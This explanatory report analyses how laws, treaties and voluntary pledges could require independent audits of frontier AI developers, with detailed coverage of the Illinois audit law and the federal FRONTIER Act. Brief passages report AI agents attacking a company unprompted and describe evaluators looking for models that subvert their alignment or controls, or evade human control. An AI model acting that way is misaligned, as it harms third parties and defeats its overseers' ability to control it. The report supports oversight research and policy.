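# How laws and treaties could require independent audits of frontier AI developers

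## Audits, inspections and the voluntary arrangements in place

In an independent audit of an AI developer, a body with no stake in the result examines the company's safety practices using non-public evidence and signs a report. The law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited in a similar way every year. The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly do not have their safety practices audited like this. As of December 2026, they largely decide for themselves which outsiders to admit, what those outsiders may see and, often, what they may publish.

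The US laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This number is a proxy for capability, which is hard to write into a statute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how audits of frontier AI should work, instead includes any general-purpose system whose performance is at most a year behind the best. The fixed threshold is easy to apply but goes out of date. The relative definition avoids this problem, but someone has to keep updating the cutoff.

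A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model. Legislators usually add a size threshold so that the heavier duties fall on the largest firms. According to Lawfare, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have provisions that apply only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage. The developer writes this document itself, which limits what some audits can achieve.

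### Four kinds of scrutiny

A developer's framework might contain only one promise, that staff will test before each release whether the model can help a novice build a biological weapon, and that the developer will delay the release if it can.

In a capability evaluation, testers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. The result applies to the model under those test conditions. A compliance audit checks whether the company did what it promised, such as whether staff ran the promised test before the release date on the version that customers received, and whether managers held the release when the result was bad. An auditor can establish this from logs, emails and interviews without judging whether the test was a good one. An adequacy assessment covers whether the test would catch a dangerous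 model, and whether holding back the release helps much if the company's own staff are already using the model. A developer can therefore pass a compliance audit with an inadequate framework.

An inspection can cover any subject an audit can, but the inspectors are officials sent by a state or an international body. The company does not choose them, and they have the legal power to enter its premises and demand records.

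METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that is probably the best-known outside evaluator, had to correct the impression that its early tests were audits. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR had piloted "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" and had no formal arrangements yet. Its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a risk report that the developer Anthropic published in February 2026. For that review, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This review was much closer to an adequacy assessment, because METR was judging the company's reasoning about risk.

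Brundage and colleagues combine compliance and adequacy in one audit. The auditor checks the company's claims, then compares its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They also want the auditor to examine the whole organisation, because a model that is never sold can still do harm, for example through theft or internal use.

### What a mandate has to contain

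A legal requirement for audits needs seven parts:

1. A duty on a defined company, so that nobody can argue about who must comply.
2. A qualified auditor, which means that someone has to decide who qualifies.
3. Access to the models, records and staff that the questions require.
4. A standard to audit against, whether the developer's framework, the statute or an outside benchmark.
5. A report that states its scope and its limits along with its findings.
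6. A recipient with power to act on the report, such as a regulator who can order a repair or stop a release.
7. A penalty for refusing the audit, obstructing it or lying to the auditor.

An audit regime can have six of these features and still fail. For example, if an excellent report on a company's failings goes only to that company, nothing will change unless the company wants to change.

A legislature can write an audit requirement into a statute. An agency can also write one into a regulation, under powers that a statute gives it, and can then revise the details without a new vote. A licence condition is stricter, because a company without the audit may not operate at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to a licence condition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War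 playbook*, he asked for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration and the technical checks that aircraft must pass.

Governments can also require audits as customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public buyers write this requirement into their contracts, with the strictest terms for health and defence. This approach needs no new regulator, but it affects only developers that want government contracts.

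Liability encourages audits less directly, by giving developers a reason to pay for them if insurers or courts treat audited developers more leniently. The legal risk is real. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, with the state's attorney general citing 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". The strength of the incentive depends on what a developer gains from being audited. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that compliance with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. That would keep the pressure on developers to be careful, but it would also remove one of the rewards a legislature might offer for submitting to an audit.

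A treaty binds states, so each state that joins has to pass or use national law to bind a company. The treaty route therefore always needs one of the domestic routes as well.

### The White House accord

The broadest arrangement in force in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page text that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring of what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor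 or evaluator, and must make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The auditor's task is worded narrowly. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a question of compliance, so an auditor could truthfully answer yes about a weak control that works as its designers intended.

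Several of the seven parts are missing altogether. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the firms should police themselves. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check her point against the text. None of the four layers obliges a company to publish the auditor's findings, or even to announce that it has hired an auditor. The signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology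 develops.

A separate federal scheme, also voluntary, gives the government early access to new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order of June 2026 asks developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The framework behind it was still secret on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it.

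### The embedded-evaluator pledges

Two of the signatories had already promised more than the accord contains. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer with continuing access, and can therefore watch how the company trains and uses a model as well as test the finished product. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to.

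Amodei's plan had three steps. The first, and the only one a company could take alone, was to embed evaluators who would check whether the developer keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. The second was common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Evaluators came first because without them nobody could verify a promise to slow down. Amodei cited bank supervisors who sit among a bank's employees as a precedent. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which he wrote that legislation is slow, so companies should act in parallel. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO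 Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too.

The parties then disagreed over the terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They were worried about protecting their trade secrets and about evaluators passing them to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

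The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October was closer to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practice, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

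Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, and is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is currently in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval to publish. Those in the highest tier, where METR is, also get employee-like access.

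An earlier METR project gives some idea of what such access is worth. On 5 November METR published an analysis, based on internal data and staff interviews, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that the work began well before the pledge and was separate from it. He also said that the company had redacted a lot, that this made METR's work harder for others to check, and that publishing the causes of the speedup would help competitors go faster too. The public learned an important fact that outsiders could not have found on their own, but it has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

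OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will run two assessments around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

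These are serious projects by credible groups, but the assessors do not have the access an employee would have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House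 accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He reads that as a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to stronger arrangements.

### Whether to compel

One argument for a legal duty is that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it wants. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rulebook, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Nobody outside the company could hold it to the earlier version. The gap between Altman's September promise and OpenAI's November pilot is a milder example of the same problem.

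Voluntary schemes also let developers choose who reviews them, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to be lenient. Pledges bind only the developers that make them, which may leave out those that most need oversight.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and measures to pace the frontier. A company that already hosts evaluators gains if its rivals must host them too, which is a reason to read the proposal with some care, but not to think it wrong.

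Those who would wait to legislate also have a good argument, based on the state of the science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of many agents: "It's a mess." A statute that named today's tests could require developers to keep running them after people had stopped trusting them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench ineffective policy but acting late may leave society exposed.

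A legal duty can also produce paperwork instead of safety. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, warn of a "checkbox exercise". Mowshowitz thinks this has already happened. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 while keeping its own policy, and he takes this to mean that one document is for the law and the other is "for real". Smaller firms worry about cost, and Lawfare notes that startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them.

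The immaturity of evaluation science counts heavily as an objection to a law that fixes what an adequate safeguard is. It counts much less against a compliance audit, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and told its board the result without a settled science of evaluation. The drawback of starting with compliance audits is that a developer who writes its own framework can write an easy one. California's SB 53 accepts this tradeoff. Developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Illinois has added a yearly independent audit.

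## The Illinois law that requires a yearly audit

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, making Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act has most of the seven parts that a mandate needs, though some are weak.

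### Which companies, and from when

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train, or start to train, a frontier model and whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting training into stages.

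The Act's $500 million revenue test counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, whatever they sell. The Daily Herald wrongly described the test as applying to models that generate more than that amount. Counting all revenue could matter to, say, a large bank that fine-tunes another company's open frontier model. Under a sentence in a 19 May draft, such a company was covered only if it met the definition for its own modified version. The enacted text omits that sentence but still seems to require that the bank itself train on the scale of 10^26 operations. A court might have to settle the point.

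The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that crosses the thresholds after that has 90 days to comply and must then retain an auditor every year. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see a first report until late 2028 or 2029.

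### What the auditor has to check

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that a third party will audit developers' "compliance", which could mean compliance with the whole Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "audits of frontier AI models", which sounds like testing. DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks.

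DLA Piper is right that the audit covers only Section 10, "Frontier AI framework". The audit clause is in that section and requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section". Legislators wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole statute, as in the rule on the auditor's access a few lines later.

Section 10 covers more than its title suggests. Under it, a large frontier developer must:

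- publish, implement and comply with a framework on ten topics, including risk thresholds, mitigations, the security of model weights and the internal use of models
- review the framework yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results
- send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months
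- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework
- redact published documents only for the reasons that the Act lists.

The audit does not cover a developer's duties to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had complied with Section 10 in a year when it hid an incident from the state. However, the framework has to describe how the company responds to incidents. If the company promises there to notify the state and then doesn't, the auditor should report that it broke its framework.

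Section 17 refers to a broader audit than the one in Section 10. It lets a developer comply with the Act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, so one that copied the Illinois audit clause word for word might not qualify. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it doesn't expand the audit in Section 10. Congress could also override the state's audit requirement entirely, a possibility that the proposed federal FRONTIER Act raises.

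### The auditor, the evidence and the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell consulting work to the developer. No official licenses or approves the auditor, so in practice the developer decides whether its auditor is competent, unless the attorney general objects. California has taken up the licensing or approval of auditors in separate legislation.

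The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The access clause does not mention staff interviews or direct use of the model, so an auditor who needs either would have to argue for it or negotiate it in the contract.

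The signed report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. This goes a little beyond compliance, since an auditor could find that a company kept its promises this year but has no reliable way of keeping them next year. The auditor must also disclose the methods, the kind of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have, so a reader should be able to tell whether an audit was based on system logs or policy documents.

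The developer receives the audit report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in the copy it shows them, so those deciding whether to sue may not see the passages they most need. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, and the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

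Only the attorney general can enforce the audit duty, and the Act gives private parties no right to sue. Under the Act's enrolled text, a court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer is liable if it fails to have an audit performed, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement that the Act forbids, or doesn't follow its own framework. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

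The penalty clause does not list obstruction of the auditor. If a developer withheld records, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without them did not meet the Act's requirements. A critical report carries no penalty in itself, though it may be good evidence that the developer broke its framework. The Act gives neither office the power to order a repair or stop a release because of an auditor's findings.

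### A lax threshold, followed faithfully

Suppose a developer's framework contains a test for biological risk. With the model's help, novices try to complete a safe simulation of the steps for making a dangerous pathogen. The developer promises to withhold the model if at least 90 percent succeed. With its next model, 60 percent succeed, compared with 5 percent of novices who have only a search engine. Managers review the result, and the company includes it in the transparency report and releases the model.

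The auditor would check that staff ran the test on the right model, that managers saw the result before the release and that the published summary is accurate. If all three are true, the auditor must report that the developer substantially complied. The report would have no material deviations to describe and would then cover the internal controls and the audit's methods.

The audit does not cover whether 90 percent is a defensible threshold. The Act requires the developer's framework to describe how it defines its thresholds, but sets no minimum. It mentions the "adequacy of mitigations" only in requiring the developer to describe how it reviews that adequacy before deployment. An auditor is free to call the threshold alarming, but the developer has hired the auditor for a narrower job and can hire a different one next year.

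The result would be different if the threshold had been 50 percent and managers had released the model anyway. The auditor would then have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could sue. If the company had instead raised its threshold from 50 to 90 percent just before the release, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, possibly after the model went on sale. The auditor would confirm that the company had published a justification, even if it was a poor one. If the company kept the 90 percent threshold but told the public that its model gave novices no meaningful help, the auditor could report a breach of the rule on false statements, unless the company had made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

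### How the mandate became law

Before sponsoring SB 315 in the House, Representative Daniel Didech introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also provided for third-party audits of large frontier developers. Another Illinois General Assembly bill, *SB3312*, had the same name as the eventual Act, but its official summary does not mention an audit.

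On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the contents of SB 315 with the text that became the Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill by 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in support of the bill, as Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. OpenAI argued that states should build a common national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. Trade groups opposed the bill and focused on the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called them an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. He also complained that Illinois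 was departing from a plan for three states to follow the same framework.

Cost is a weak argument against a law with a $500 million revenue threshold, because a company that size can pay for an audit. Kudon replied that $500 million will not be much money as the industry grows, which is a reason to revisit the threshold later.

The more damaging criticism came from John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, who said he saw nothing in the first draft to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. That draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, contained no rule on the auditor's competence or financial ties. On 19 May, Edly-Allen filed a rewritten version, the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and its audit clause became law.

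| | Draft of 11 May | Rewritten clause, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Auditor | Must follow best practices | Must also be competent and have no financial interest in the developer |
| Access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| Failures in the report | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
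| Redactions in the copy officials can request | Only those federal law requires | Also for trade secrets, security and public safety |

The amendments strengthened the rules for the auditor but weakened those for the report. Changing "noncompliance" to "material deviations" lets an auditor leave out small breaches, even though the penalty clause has no exception for them. Schweikert reports that the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans made recommendations or requests for the amendments, but does not attribute particular changes to any of them. Anthropic, which will have to undergo the audit, therefore had some part in designing it.

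Curran voted for the new clause in committee and later became a co-sponsor. The committee vote was 13 to 0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026) vote sheet. Ninia Linero, representing the trade group TechNet, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. This overstates what the auditor decides, because the Act doesn't require a verdict on whether a model is safe. But terms such as "substantially" and "material" do call for judgement. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. Financial auditors have spent decades working out what it means, but auditors of frontier AI have no comparable body of practice yet.

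### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as substantially harmonised, but neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from developers' own documents and compliance claims to independent verification.

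New York's attorney general can already seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, the same amounts as in Illinois. But the state has no routine way to find out whether a developer has failed to comply. The Illinois audit may help a little. If a developer uses one framework nationwide, officials in New York and California can read the published Illinois report and look for breaches of their own laws.

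Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a New York audit bill on 15 May 2026, four days after the first Illinois draft. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would add a yearly review by a "third party verifier" to the RAISE Act. The main check would be narrower than in Illinois because it would cover compliance with the framework, not with a whole section of the law. But the verifier would also report whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and government were inconsistent with the findings.

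The New York bill is stronger in several other respects. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at a frontier developer for a time afterwards. The state office that administers the law would set the level of access by regulation and review its rules every year. Officials could inspect the unredacted report. The verifier would publish the summary instead of the developer, which makes it harder for a company to make a bad result look good. Penalties would apply to any breach of the audit section, including a refusal of access. The bill is weaker on publicity because the public would get only the summary, while Illinois requires the company to publish the report itself, with redactions.

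### Whether the audit rewards weak promises

A developer that promises a specific test before every release takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate testing", because the specific promise is easier to break and a developer that breaks it faces a bad report and a fine. The more careful developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to make its framework vaguer. Mowshowitz's observation that Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its own safety policy fits this worry. SB 53 requires no audit, and an audit makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach.

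Defenders of compliance audits can reply that a promise the state can enforce, even a modest one, is worth more than an ambitious promise the company can quietly drop. Under the Illinois law, a developer could still remove a pledge from its framework, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons. Until then, an auditor would check whether the developer was keeping the pledge.

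The audit also makes weak promises easier to see. In the example above, the framework shows the 90 percent threshold, the transparency report shows that 60 percent of novices succeeded, and the auditor confirms that both documents are accurate. Rival companies, journalists and legislators can then judge the threshold. This seems to be the best argument for the Illinois approach, but it holds only if the company doesn't redact the figures and somebody with influence reads them. Schweikert quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the law a positive development but a low baseline, and worries that such modest standards could become the long-term norm.

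New York's bill would address part of the problem by requiring its verifier to report where a framework needs more "clarity and detail" before anyone can properly assess compliance. A promise of "appropriate testing" would then at least draw a public comment from the verifier. A threshold of 90 percent would still pass in New York, as it would in Illinois, because it is clear even if it is lax.

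## The federal bill for audits across the United States

A bill in Congress would have an outside body assess whether developers' safety thresholds are good enough, at least for the largest companies. Neither the Illinois audit nor the review in New York's bill would settle that question. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It would require audits nationwide, let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, and stop states from requiring audits of their own.

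The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which the same two members released on 4 June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). President Trump had signed his order on voluntary pre-release reviews days before. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explained that the draft would turn the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. The July bill kept the provisions on transparency and auditing but dropped the protection for whistleblowers. An employee could still report an incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, as any member of the public could, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee. The advocacy group ARI prefers the bill to the draft but objects to this gap and to the limits on state law in *FRONTIER Act Improves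 on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

### Two tiers of developer

The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It then sorts developers by their total revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, including that of their affiliates.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
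| AI spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What it needs | Compliance audit | Compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |
| Who does it | A competent third party | For the assessment, a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |
| How often | Yearly | Assessment report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | For the assessment, the developer and the government at the same time |

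The bill would cover only companies that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. In the lower tier, the spending test will usually determine whether a company is covered, since $50 million in revenue over three years is very little for a company that spends $1 billion on AI. The bill would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales, which the Illinois revenue test excludes. But it would leave out some companies that Illinois includes, such as a retailer with revenue of $50 billion a year that trained a frontier model and spent $800 million on AI over three years.

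A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This restriction is odd because the bill directs the official to consider better algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing power, which is normally a reason to lower the threshold.

The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois clause, with much the same rules on the auditor's competence and fee and on the contents of the signed report. The auditor would have a clearer right to interview staff and examine systems than under the Illinois clause. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might prevent a developer from making only very weak promises, depending on how demanding the requirements are. But the federal audit covers only compliance with the framework, while the Illinois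 audit also covers the developer's transparency reports and its public statements about risk.

The rules on who can see unredacted audit reports are inconsistent. A developer that redacts a published document must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue, is entitled only to the redacted compliance audit. Both officials can, however, demand the unredacted report of an IVO's assessment and the evidence behind it.

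Those assessments go much further than the audit. The IVO examines whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. The developer can impose security rules on the IVO only if they are narrowly tailored, and the IVO must disclose any material limit on its access. If the IVO learns between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because a model has gained a new capability, it must tell the government within seven days. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, such as after a safety incident.

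Compliance audits would start a year after the bill became law. The start of the assessments is less certain, because developers would have a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with the capacity to do the work. The Under Secretary would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days, but would have no deadline for granting a licence. If no applicant qualified, the largest developers would face only the compliance audit.

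### Weighing a model's benefits against a catastrophe

An IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The June draft already defined this phrase, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In the July bill, it means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

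Taken literally, the standard requires comparing a model's benefits with its expected harm. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over the next year, and the worst it could do is help someone start a pandemic that kills ten million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the pandemic would be a $100 trillion loss. The benefits would outweigh the expected loss as long as the chance of the pandemic was below 1 in 5,000.

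No test available today can show whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50,000. In the biological test from the Illinois example, 60 percent of novices completed a safe simulation with the model's help. To turn that result into a yearly chance of an attack, the IVO would need to know how many people want to attempt one, whether they could get the materials and how often the developer's filters would stop them, most of which it would have to guess.

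The benefits are no easier to estimate, because the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or whether to subtract benefits that customers could get from a rival's model. A larger estimate also permits more risk. If the benefits in the example were $40 billion, the acceptable chance of a pandemic would double to 1 in 2,500, so the developer with the most customers might be allowed the most dangerous model.

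The standard also does not require developers to take cheap precautions. A developer meets it once the benefits outweigh the risk, even if a simple filter would halve the remaining risk. A common test of negligence is whether a further precaution would cost less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Under that test, an auditor would at least be evaluating specific safeguards, which is easier than evaluating a model's total effect on the world.

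In practice, IVOs would probably apply pre-approved tests instead of doing the calculation. To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The Commerce Department would therefore in effect decide how much risk to accept, which is reasonable because that is a political judgement. The department would have to put its minimum requirements for assessments out for public comment, but the bill doesn't require it to publish the plans, so outsiders might never see the most important thresholds.

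Even a vague standard would catch some bad frameworks that pass a compliance audit. An IVO would not need an exact probability to report that a developer's 90 percent threshold for novices was far too high and recommend a lower one or stronger safeguards. The standard works for clear cases like this one, but two competent IVOs could easily disagree about a model with large benefits and a small, disputed chance of disaster.

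### What happens after a bad assessment

If an IVO delivers a report on 1 March finding a developer's biological safeguards inadequate, the developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do about the report's recommendations. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By 31 March the developer must send the government a response that includes the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

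The developer can sell the model throughout this month, and it may be able to reject the recommendations. The bill penalises a very large developer that fails to retain an IVO, denies it access, misses a required report or misleads the government in its response. It contains no penalty for openly leaving safeguards inadequate. The Commerce Department must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which could close this gap. But the penalty clause lists particular subsections of the bill and omits those rules, so a developer could fairly argue that ignoring them carries no fine.

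The penalties are otherwise much heavier than in Illinois. A developer that fails to follow its own framework, skips an audit or obstructs an IVO could have to pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. State attorneys general who sign up to receive the federal reports could also sue, but their cases would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same breach.

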